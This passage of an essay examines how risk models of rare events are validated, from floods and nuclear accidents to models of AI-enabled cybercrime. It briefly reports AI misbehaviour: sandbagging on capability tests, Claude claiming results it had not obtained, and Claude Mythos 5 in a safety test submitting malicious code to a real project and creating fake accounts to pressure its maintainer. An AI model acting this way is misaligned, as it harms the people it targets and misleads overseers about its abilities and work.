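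(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

For a rare event that doesn't happen, forecasts of 3% and 0.3% score:

0.03² = 0.0009

0.003² = 0.000009

The two forecasts in the second pair differ by a factor of ten, but their scores are almost the same. A forecaster could exaggerate every rare risk tenfold and still rank almost as high on a leaderboard made up mostly of ordinary questions.

A ranking also shows only who did better than whom. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record would mean little if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. The institute's comparison with superforecasters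 also relies on human forecasts from 2024, statistically adjusted for the questions that came later.

Unprecedented events also remove one of AI systems' greatest strengths. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that their main advantage over people is the ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. An AI system can read thousands of reports on past epidemics in an afternoon, but none describes an epidemic that an amateur caused with the help of AI. The system would have to choose which past cases are similar enough to use, and reasonable choices could produce very different forecasts.

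Forecasts of AI progress have been poor even where the answers came quickly. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts attribute the misses to a single run of bad luck, because measures of AI progress tend to rise together. Others suspect that starting from past rates works badly in this field. If they are right, the error will affect both methods, because a forecaster who underestimates AI will underestimate several factors in a model of misuse as well as the total.

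AI systems have also had trouble with conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Newer systems have probably improved, but the people the blog consulted at the institute still considered them worse than superforecasters. This matters for AIRO, which relies entirely on conditional forecasts to link capability to catastrophe.

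The institute is now testing this ability in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then compare an AI's conditional forecasts with these frequencies, which is impossible with real history. A good result would be encouraging, but the game doesn't capture how real attackers and defenders change the rules they play by.

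Forecasters' track records matter most when a question resembles ones they have already answered. Some inputs to a model of AI misuse are like this, such as yearly losses from cybercrime. Reported losses in the United States roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. LEAP's median expert predicts $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so the panel expects growth to slow in either case. The experts also predicted $25 billion and $31 billion for 2026, which the FBI's next annual total will help to check.

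## Validating a model of something that has not happened

The town's analysts can't check their forecast against next year's figures. Their simulation gives a 0.4% chance each year that water tops the wall, so if the model is right, the average wait for a flood is 250 years. A flood next winter wouldn't prove the forecast wrong either, because a rare event can happen in any year. The council still has to decide now whether the model is good enough to justify a higher wall.

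Modellers disagree about what validation can establish. The US Department of Energy once defined it as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

### Truth and adequacy

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that no model of nature can be proven true. Many of their examples were models of groundwater and rock, including those for a proposed nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The conclusion of a mathematical proof can be certain because the proof is a closed system, which contains everything that bears on the conclusion. A model of a valley is open because its builders know the soil at only a few points, their measurements depend on further assumptions, and something outside the model can always interfere.

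They illustrate this with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Suppose it rains, but a death in the family calls the author away. A visitor who finds nobody at home will think the statement was false, when it was only incomplete. On another day the visitor finds the author at home revising the paper and concludes that it is raining, although the sun is out and the author stayed in because the paper seemed important.

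A correct prediction does not prove a model, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled. If a town's flood model puts every surge 20 cm too high and every river flood 20 cm too low, it will match the gauge when the two coincide and be wrong when only one occurs. Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees. More numerous and varied successes make a model more likely to be sound, but no number of them makes it certain.

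Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks that confirming a model is also usually the wrong aim, because modellers often know from the start that their model is false. The town's model, for instance, simply adds surge and river flow, although a high sea can also hold the river back. Parker would ask whether the model is adequate for a purpose, meaning that certain users, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose.

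Suppose a higher wall is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a flood is above 0.1%. The town's estimate of 0.4% then leads to the right decision even if the true figure is 0.2% or 1%. An insurer who used the same estimate to set premiums could lose a lot of money.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of this idea. Some scientists working on nuclear waste had written that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. The objection was that this assumes the regulations are adequate. This is fair, but the town's council can at least debate the 0.1% threshold in public, whereas it can't debate whether a hydrological model is true.

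A harder problem is that nobody can directly test whether a model is adequate for a rare event. Parker gives the example of a model that simulates how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists don't want to wait for the accident, so they might check how well the model simulates the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, good results are only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor.

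### Indirect tests

The individual failures that make up a rare event are the easiest part to test, because they happen often enough to count. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes several studies that compared the numbers in reactor risk assessments with operating experience. The failure rates of components were generally consistent with experience, as were those of four of the five types of safety system compared. The fifth type had too little data. Experts' early guesses about how often accidents start were too high, so they erred on the side of caution.

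A model can have accurate parts and still leave out an important pathway. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 gave only a cursory analysis of that year's fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, and analysts developed detailed fire models only afterwards. A later French study found that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as likely with the reactor shut down or at low power as at full power. More testing of individual parts, such as pumps, would not have revealed either gap.

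A hindcast tests the whole model by checking whether it reproduces past outcomes that its builders did not use. It is good at exposing bad models, provided the builders don't then adjust the model until it fits. Oreskes and colleagues complain that hydrologists nearly always do adjust it, which makes the hindcast part of the fitting process instead of a test. Even a model that passes without adjustment may still forecast badly. They cite a review of five groundwater models whose forecasts other researchers later compared with events, and none had been accurate. Some models were based on a wrong understanding of the system, and others did not account for later changes in conditions such as climate.

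Hindcasts are especially hard to use with models of AI misuse that rely on simulated experts, because a language model asked to "forecast" the ransomware attacks of 2024 may have been trained on reports of them. Instructing it to ignore those reports offers little protection. Human experts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

*Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) proposes that a model's test should be as hard as its intended use. If the model will be used on the same river in a similar climate, holding back part of the record for testing is enough. If it will be used on a river without records, modellers should fit it to one river and test it on a neighbouring one. If it will be used in a changed climate, they should fit it to wet years and test it on dry ones, or the reverse. The hardest test changes both the river and the climate.

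Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2011), in *Pathologies of hydrological models used in changing climatic conditions*, reviewed studies that had used tests of this kind. One fitted four models to the wettest and driest periods of 61 Australian catchments. The models did worse as the difference in rainfall between periods grew, and those fitted to wet or average years did worse on dry years than those fitted to dry years did on wet or average ones. A study of a South Korean river found instead that settings from dry periods worked especially badly in other periods. In about two-thirds of 17 African catchments, the settings stayed stable over time.

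Mixed results like these make the test useful, since a test that every model passed would not help in choosing between them. But the test can cover only contrasts already in the record. Coron and colleagues give the example of groundwater that moves between catchments and affects a river only in a long drought. If no drought on record was severe enough, a model without this process could pass the test and fail in the next drought. Klemeš himself considered even complete success necessary but not sufficient for adequacy.

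The same test would be valuable for AI misuse. Analysts could use the systems of 2023 and 2024 to estimate how AI affects attackers' success, then check the estimate against attacks that used the much stronger systems of 2026. They would need to know which system each attacker used, but Murray and colleagues report that there is little data on harm that can be directly linked to AI.

Sensitivity analysis needs no data on outcomes, because the analyst changes one input at a time and records how much the model's estimate changes. In a model that multiplies its factors, doubling any of them doubles the total, so the factors with the widest plausible ranges deserve the most attention. SaferAI's ransomware baseline allowed for 1 to 40 criminal groups, so better information about the number of groups could narrow the estimate more than a precise success rate would.

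Sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs that a model includes. SaferAI's models take benchmark scores at face value, so the analysis would miss the possibility that testers fail to bring out all of an AI system's abilities, or that the system deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if a model included it.

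Analysts can also compare a detailed model with a simpler one. A curve fitted to yearly high water should give the town roughly the same chance of a 2-metre rise as the simulation, because such rises are in the record. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the gauge data can show which. They may also disagree about a 3.2-metre rise, but nobody could tell which is better. Agreement at that height would be only mildly reassuring, since both may rely on the same few decades of data.

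Analysts can check a model against intermediate events, which can lead to the disaster but happen more often. The town's model might predict that a surge and a river flood each add at least 1.2 metres on the same day about once in ten years, which the analysts could check within a few decades. In a similar programme for reactors, American regulators examine incidents that could have led to core damage and estimate how likely each was to do so. If a fleet had ten such incidents a year and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going further, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.01 a year. That figure still depends partly on a model, because only the number of incidents is observed and the 1 in 1,000 is estimated.

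### Years without an event

A quiet record is also evidence, but, as with biological attacks, it sets only a loose upper limit. Suppose the yearly probability of an event is *p* and doesn't change. The chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without the event rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%. A forecaster who had put the risk at 20% a year could still defend that estimate.

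| Years without an event | Highest yearly probability not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Years without the event also provide little evidence about which of two low estimates is more accurate. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of the event at 0.1%, another puts it at 1%, and an official considers them equally credible. The chance of a decade without the event is 99% under the first model and 90% under the second. After such a decade, the official should be 52% confident in the first model. If the event had happened during the decade, the official should be about 91% confident in the second.

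The calculation assumes conditions stay the same, but in AI they do not. The years before 2023 provide almost no evidence about attacks that use 2026 systems. If a new generation of systems appears every year, the relevant record may never be longer than a year, and one year without an attack excludes only annual probabilities above 95%.

Pooling similar cases can make the record longer. If 400 towns each go ten years without a flood, that makes 4,000 town-years, enough to exclude a yearly chance above about 0.07% in any one town. This works only if the towns are similar enough to count together and one storm can't flood many of them at once.

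### The nuclear accident record

Nuclear power has the best record for comparing predicted accident rates with observed ones. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight accidents at commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The manufacturers of three newer designs had predicted core damage once in about 1.4 million, 2 million and 10 million reactor-years. If the true rate for all reactors had been one in 10 million, the expected number of accidents in those 15,247 reactor-years would have been 0.0015.

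Raju concludes that the record rules out the industry's predictions, even after allowing for large improvements in safety over time and differences between regions. But no reactor of the first two designs was running by 2012, so the record cannot directly contradict a claim about them. It does show that, for the manufacturers to be right, their designs would have to be roughly 700 to 5,000 times safer than past reactors. The main evidence for this was the kind of model in dispute.

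Analysts also disagree about what to count. Siu and colleagues list several estimates made after the Fukushima accident, including two by the physicist Thomas Cochran and one by an analyst named Kaiser. The table shows them alongside Raju's.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011), any reactor once connected to a grid | 11 | 1,300 |
| Raju, significant melting at commercial reactors | 8 | 1,900 |
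| Raju, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 2,500 |
| Cochran (2012), without doubtful cases | 6 | 2,600 |
| Kaiser, only the most serious, with Fukushima as one | 3 | about 5,000 |

Raju and Cochran each count six core damage accidents, but their lists share only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju includes an accident at Saint-Laurent in France that melted 50 kg of fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines core damage as harm to the fuel that could significantly affect public health if the released material escaped, and people could reasonably disagree about whether melting 50 kg meets that definition.

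Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total years of operation. This is correct when calculating the average accident rate. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence against a model.

These choices can change whether the record counts against a model. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies an expected 0.76 melts in the world's record. If accidents are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 700,000, of six or more about 1 in 7,000, and of three or more about 1 in 24. However, the study covered American reactors, and Three Mile Island is the only American reactor on Raju's list. At the study's rate, about 100 reactors running for 35 years would have a 16% chance of at least one melt, so the American record is only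 weak evidence against the estimate.

Siu and colleagues object that counting past accidents treats all reactors as interchangeable. Recent risk assessments for American boiling water reactors range from one core-damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in about 12,500, depending on the plant. Counting past accidents also ignores the changes that operators made because of them.

This is a good reason not to use a world average to regulate a particular plant. It is a less convincing defence of the models, because engineers can fix the cause of any accident and then argue that the accident no longer counts. A model always defended this way could never be shown to be wrong. The repairs also don't address causes that nobody has found yet. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the models and the record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods, which seems the right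 use of such a gap.

### Checks on models of AI misuse

Models of AI misuse have no record comparable to 15,247 reactor-years, so modelers have mostly tested the process that produced the numbers. For example, SaferAI had a cybersecurity expert review twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasons for those three to match.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Expert's view |
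|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three falsified values, and each time leaned towards the original figure. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review works as intended, at least for cybersecurity. The test was fairly easy, because the expert knew that some values might be false and the team had moved the false ones by 20 to 65 percentage points. The published logs give comments only on the falsified values, so they would look the same if the expert had objected to all twelve.

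Even a much harder version of the test would test only the review. It treated the team's own estimates as the correct answers, though the team had warned that the sources for each were weak. If malicious code actually runs successfully 20% of the time, an expert who corrects 85% to 60% passes the test but is still 40 points too high. All three figures also describe attacks without AI, so the test does not cover uplift, the most important part of the model.

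SaferAI also checked its simulated experts for consistency. When the team described the same AI systems by their scores on two different benchmarks, the simulated experts' estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. Large differences would have cast doubt on the estimates, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods could both be wrong even when they agree.

Modellers could use tests that the forecast itself could fail. An uplift study, for example, compares how well one group of people performs a task with an AI system and how well another group performs it without one. Modellers could publish their prediction of the difference before the study starts. This would test one step of the forecast under controlled conditions, but not whether criminals behave like the study's participants.

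Another of their tests concerns double extortion, in which criminals lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware group will make substantially more of these attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track these groups to notice. If AI reaches that level and attacks per group stay flat, that would be evidence against the model.

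The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

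Publishing the predictions beforehand prevents the kind of argument that followed Fukushima, when analysts chose what to count after they knew what had happened. But predictions about how an attack will occur don't test estimates of how likely it is. Ten years without an attack would leave the predictions untested, and an attack that matched all nine predictions would not show whether its yearly chance had been 1% or 20%.

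Nine predictions about one event also provide fewer than nine separate tests. If each had an even chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of getting all nine right by luck would be 1 in 512. If all nine depended on a single fact, such as what sort of AI system the attackers used, that chance could be as high as 1 in 2.

### Cyber losses and predicted uplift

Smaller cyberattacks happen all the time, so their cost ought to be a better test. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts AI will raise damage tenfold and consistent yearly figures show no effect, that is significant evidence against the model.

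The doubling of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI between 2022 and 2025 is not clear evidence of uplift, because losses had grown faster before that. They nearly tripled from about $3.5 billion in 2019 to about $10 billion in 2022, according to the FBI's annual reports, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period. Capable AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals can't show this.

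The figures for one type of fraud fit the models less well. SaferAI's largest predicted uplift was for invoice fraud through deceptive emails. Business email compromise, the FBI's closest category, cost victims about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. By then AI had been writing fluent emails for two years. This doesn't refute the model, because it covers amateurs using the stronger AI of late 2025, while the FBI's category includes professional gangs. But it does suggest that a lack of well-written emails was not the main limit on this fraud.

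The total for 2026 will not settle the matter either. If it keeps growing as it has over the past three years, it will reach about $26 billion, close to the LEAP panel's forecast for slow AI progress. A total near that figure would be compatible with slow progress, no AI effect, or a large AI effect offset by better defences.

The difficulty is that a yearly total combines several quantities that change together:

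reported losses = attempts × success rate × damage per success × share of losses reported

Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts, better defences halve the success rate, and the share of losses that victims report rises from 10% to 15%. Reported losses then rise by 50%, although actual losses haven't changed and AI has increased attempts by 100%.

Attackers also move between kinds of crime. The FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business, wages and repair costs, so if criminals switched from fraud to ransomware, reported losses could fall while victims were worse off. By the time analysts have a full year of figures, attackers may also be using AI systems two generations newer than those the risk model described. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the abilities of the best downloadable AI models separately from those of the best closed ones, since attackers may use the two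 differently.

Comparing crimes that AI is expected to make easier with crimes that it isn't would remove some of these problems. Suppose reported losses from scams that rely on written persuasion triple over a period in which losses from stolen bank cards double. A general rise in reporting would affect both, so the remaining factor of 1.5 might be due to AI. That factor would overestimate AI's effect if card thieves had switched to scams, because the switch would raise scam losses and lower card losses.

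Companies that see attacks as they happen have better data for checking a model than analysts who depend on victims to report what they lost. Murray and colleagues mention Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which face enough attacks to notice a change in how often criminals attempt a particular step or succeed at it. With such data, analysts could check the number of attempts and the success rate separately.

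## How the premises fare when AI capability and misuse combine

If data from a company like Microsoft showed that criminals succeed at some step of an attack twice as often as a risk model predicted, analysts could correct the predicted rate. The data would help less if attackers had found a route missing from the model, because nobody would be counting attempts along it. None of the four premises fully holds for models of AI misuse, but a missing route is the hardest fault to notice.

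The first premise, that the parts are known, holds fairly well. Attackers still have to get into a network, extend their access and do harm there, and defenders have watched people do this for decades. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, points out that AI is well suited to attacks because they consist of structured steps with quick feedback on whether each one worked. The same structure makes attacks easier to model.

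The second premise, that relations persist, is weaker because criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Clop, which was once known for double extortion but now increasingly steals data without locking it. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies counts an attack as successful only if the criminals lock the data, so it leaves out attacks that only steal it.

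The third premise, known dependence, only partly holds. SaferAI treats the attackers' AI as a common cause of success at every step, but its models have no variable for causes that weaken many victims at once.

### When a benchmark stops being informative

SaferAI's models also depend on a working measure of AI capability. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench partly because AI had not yet saturated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% of its tasks in late 2025. AI World reports that Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated in its report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, only a few months after SaferAI published its models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks and it solved all of them, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the company's technical report on the model.

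It is less clear whether the other benchmark is saturated. *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether AI can detect, exploit and patch real flaws in 25 software systems, and the best result SaferAI knew of in late 2025 was 12.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, a public table of results, covers ten AI systems and 24 tasks, but 72% of its cells are empty, which leaves too little data to tell. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated attacks, so scores on BountyBench have probably risen a good deal.

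Suppose experts thought that a step would succeed 40% of the time without AI, 50% with an AI that could solve half of Cybench, and 60% with one that could solve all of it. The model then gives 60% for Mythos Preview and every later system, however capable. If more capable AI makes the step easier, 60% is only a lower limit for those later systems, and the model can't show how fast the risk is growing. This problem is smaller than it might have been because SaferAI's experts expected risk to rise more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores.

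A harder benchmark would restore the measure, but experts would have to estimate every affected factor again. The new tests should also be more like real attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, since both hacking puzzles and passive, vulnerable networks may be close to saturation. Active defenders may still detect an AI that can get through an undefended network.

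### Attacks missing from the list

The fourth premise is that the list of pathways is complete enough. SaferAI's preference for common attacks makes the baseline easier to estimate. But leaving out unrealistic attacks, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, also removes those that only AI would make realistic, which are the new combinations a forecaster most wants to find.

Leaving attacks out makes the estimated total too low and can also distort the estimate of uplift. The figures in this table are invented.

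| Yearly harm | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the list | $60 million | $120 million |
| Attacks not on the list | $40 million | $200 million |
| All attacks | $100 million | $320 million |

A model could be exactly right about every attack on its list and still underestimate how much AI increases total harm. If the listed attacks cause 60% of the harm without AI but only 38% with it, and AI doubles the harm from those attacks, then total harm more than triples.

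Some attacks are easy to describe even though nobody attempts them yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the industrial controls of a uranium plant. They assume a baseline of zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst must instead estimate directly how many people would try once AI made the attack possible. The harm is proportional to that number, and there are no past attacks from which to judge whether it should be 1 or 100.

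The analyst can still use evidence about similar people. If 2,000 hobbyists a year attack easier targets, and 1 in 200 would prefer the plant if they had the skill, then 10 of them would attack the plant each year. The first number can come from police or company records. The second is a guess, but critics can see it and dispute it. Murray and colleagues consider this a different kind of problem from estimating how an existing kind of attack will change.

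They say that entirely new kinds of attack need a different approach. SaferAI builds its scenarios from ATT&CK, a catalogue of behaviour already observed, and experts can't estimate the chance of success at a step nobody has described.

A partial remedy would be to measure what share of past losses the scenario lists missed. If a quarter of each year's losses came from attacks that fitted none of the scenarios drawn up the year before, an analyst could divide the model's total by 0.75, which raises it by a third. But this assumes that surprises will keep causing the same share of losses, and AI may well increase that share.

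### Defence held fixed

In SaferAI's models, attackers improve while defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Aldasoro and colleagues add that costs may favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

They estimate that a full attack costs about $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest AI models. Cheaper attempts don't necessarily make each success cheaper. If a $7,500 attempt works half the time and a $75 attempt works 1 time in 200, each success costs $15,000 on average either way. But many more people can afford $75, so the number of attempts could grow even if the cost of a success doesn't fall.

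Defenders are already responding. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the monthly number of security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Across all software, researchers and companies reported about 10 critical flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. It is hard to say whether defenders or attackers gain more from these discoveries. Every flaw a maintainer fixes is one fewer for attackers to find, but once the flaw is published, attackers know where to look on machines that lack the fix. The counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in the number of people searching for flaws.

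Assuming that defences stay fixed can change a forecast substantially. In an invented example, a program has 100 hidden flaws and attackers find 2% of them in a year. If AI raises that share to 10%, a model with fixed defences forecasts that the number of flaws attackers can use will rise from 2 to 10. But if the program's maintainers first use AI to remove 80 of the flaws, attackers find 10% of the remaining 20, which is still 2. If only half of the program's users install the fixes, the average user is exposed to 6. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly people update their software as well as on what AI can do.

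### Rare extreme losses

SaferAI's experts estimated the average damage of a successful attack and their uncertainty about it. Murray and colleagues admit that this method captures rare catastrophes poorly, because people find it hard to judge intuitively how often such events occur and how large they are.

Suppose 99 of every 100 thefts cost $10 million and the other costs $6 billion. The average is about $70 million. An expert who has seen only ordinary thefts might give $10 million as the most likely value, with limits of $1 million and $100 million. SaferAI's formula turns these answers into an average of $23.5 million, about a third of the correct figure, although the expert was right about 99% of thefts.

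Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the tail separately. They also think decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount, which is the risk curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended in 1981.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage, and that the AI had carried out much of the work. The company said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

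A model built before the campaign could have included this pathway. SaferAI's espionage model already includes a highly capable attacker, a familiar sequence of steps, and AI that can help with each one. The campaign mostly used AI to replace human labour in those steps.

The numerical estimates would have been more of a problem. SaferAI's estimate for espionage had fallen, partly because its simulated experts' answers included a concern that AI would hinder a skilled group. The group behind this campaign found AI useful enough to hand over much of its work, but a single campaign doesn't show that the yearly harm from espionage rose, and nobody knows what the group would have done without AI. The concern also had some basis, since Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed results it had not obtained.

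The campaign suggests that the number of attempts per attacker should have more weight than it has in SaferAI's models, because a team that uses AI for most of the work can work on many targets at once.

### The theft from Binance

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the previous record for such a theft was $1.5 billion, and that the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking unit. An analyst who treated the old record as the worst case would have underestimated the loss by a factor of about four.

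The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account. The attackers compromised one engineer's computer in June and deceived another employee with a fake recruitment process in September. In October they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines, through which they eventually reached the money.

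Deception, stolen passwords and gradual movement through a network all appear in existing models. The hijacked tool doesn't, because SaferAI's capability variable describes only the AI that attackers bring with them. Before the theft, an analyst could have added a branch for it by asking how many companies give AI tools access to sensitive systems and how well they protect those tools. Better AI would probably encourage more companies to give AI tools this access, so AI capability can raise the risk through the victim as well as the attacker.

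The nine scenarios also omit state-backed attackers who want money. The attackers who want money are all at the three lower skill levels, while those at the two highest levels carry out sabotage or espionage. State-backed cryptocurrency theft was well known before 2026, so its absence is due to how the scenarios were chosen, not to any difficulty in foreseeing it.

Recording each step as a success or a failure can be misleading. Binance noticed the June break-in, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, so a model would count it as a failed attack. But the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues, which may have helped them later.

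It isn't clear how much of the loss is due to AI, because the attackers might have found another way to reach the same machines without the hijacked tool. The size of the loss also depends on whether one counts the stolen assets that Binance says it froze or intercepted, which were worth about $2.85 billion.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of websites. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers used an AI model to find two critical flaws in it in August 2026, although a person decided where to look. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and the PHP Foundation rushed out fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The lead was short, since Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon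 recorded the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October.

By 26 October, one group of researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no known widespread exploitation at that point. Attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy server, but he had deliberately made it easy to attack.

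Later reports describe victims but still no mass exploitation. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers broke into 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations linked to the US government. About three weeks after the fixes, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

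A model built beforehand could have included this route, since SaferAI's two ransomware scenarios begin with a weakness in a program exposed to the internet. But those models estimate an average chance of success, whereas a flaw in shared software weakens millions of machines in the same week. If such an attack normally succeeds 1% of the time, but succeeds 20% of the time in one year out of 20, the long-run average is about 2%. Using that average every year would overstate the risk in most years and greatly understate it in the rare year when it is highest.

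In October 2026 the number of attempts rose sharply, but the success rate stayed very low. A week after the fixes, about 32.5 million PHP services were still running versions listed as vulnerable. If attackers had broken into even 1% of them, there would have been 325,000 victims. Only about a quarter of the services that reveal their version had the update, so patching alone probably doesn't explain the small number of break-ins. A more important reason may be that attacks that work in a laboratory often fail on servers with different settings. However, the most attractive targets may have been the first to update or go offline, and the version numbers are unreliable.

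Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the attack programs in circulation were written with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. In this case AI seems to have increased attempts by unskilled attackers much more than their successes. That may change, since SC Media reports that one security company has built a far more reliable version of the attack but has not released it.

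Some of the harm may also come later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that criminals often wait weeks before using stolen passwords, and that installing a fix doesn't get the passwords back. By the time the criminals use them, the victim may not connect the new attack with the old flaw, and an analyst might count the attack under a different scenario.

### Harm without a human attacker

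In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access left on and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. According to the institute's October report, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but caused no harm.

Nobody had set out to attack the project. SaferAI's models begin with a human attacker, so if there are no attackers, the expected harm is zero. That is reasonable for a misuse model, and Murray and colleagues mention loss of control over AI as a separate risk. But a company that used only misuse models would leave this pathway out of its total expected harm.

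Counting the AI as one more attacker would not be enough, because the harm doesn't depend on how many people have a motive. A more suitable equation would be:

yearly harm = tasks given to AI agents × chance of a harmful action per task × chance that nobody stops it × damage

Companies can count the tasks that AI agents perform, but the chance of a harmful action is hard to measure because it may be tiny. If testers run 1,000 tasks and see no harmful action, they can rule out only probabilities above about 0.3% per task, at 95% confidence. If people give agents 100 million similar tasks a year, a 0.3% rate would still mean harmful actions in about 300,000 of them.

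A single incident is even weaker evidence of how often such actions occur in ordinary use, especially when it happened with the safeguards off. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, so it had not simply mistaken the project for part of the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, so the chance of a harmful action varies between models. All copies of a model have the same tendency, which makes the model a shared cause of incidents in many places.

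### Which faults modellers can repair

Supporters of risk modelling can reply that none of these faults is permanent. Murray and colleagues expect analysts to keep updating their models and to drop those that no longer fit. Analysts can do this before any harm occurs if the new risk is a combination of known parts. In the Binance branch, AI tools inside companies, stolen credentials and state-backed thieves were all familiar, so no new science was needed. Somebody only had to think of combining them, which Woo's search for worse versions of past events is meant to encourage.

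Linking the risk models would fill another gap. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, criminals steal login details and sell them, but most of the damage comes later, when the buyers use them. Murray and colleagues estimated that second stage only roughly, and suggest connecting the scenario to their ransomware model instead. The same approach could connect the PHP flaws to later attacks that use stolen passwords. Analysts would have to avoid double-counting harm. If stolen login details lead to $20 million of ransomware damage that the ransomware model already includes, adding the two totals would count it twice.

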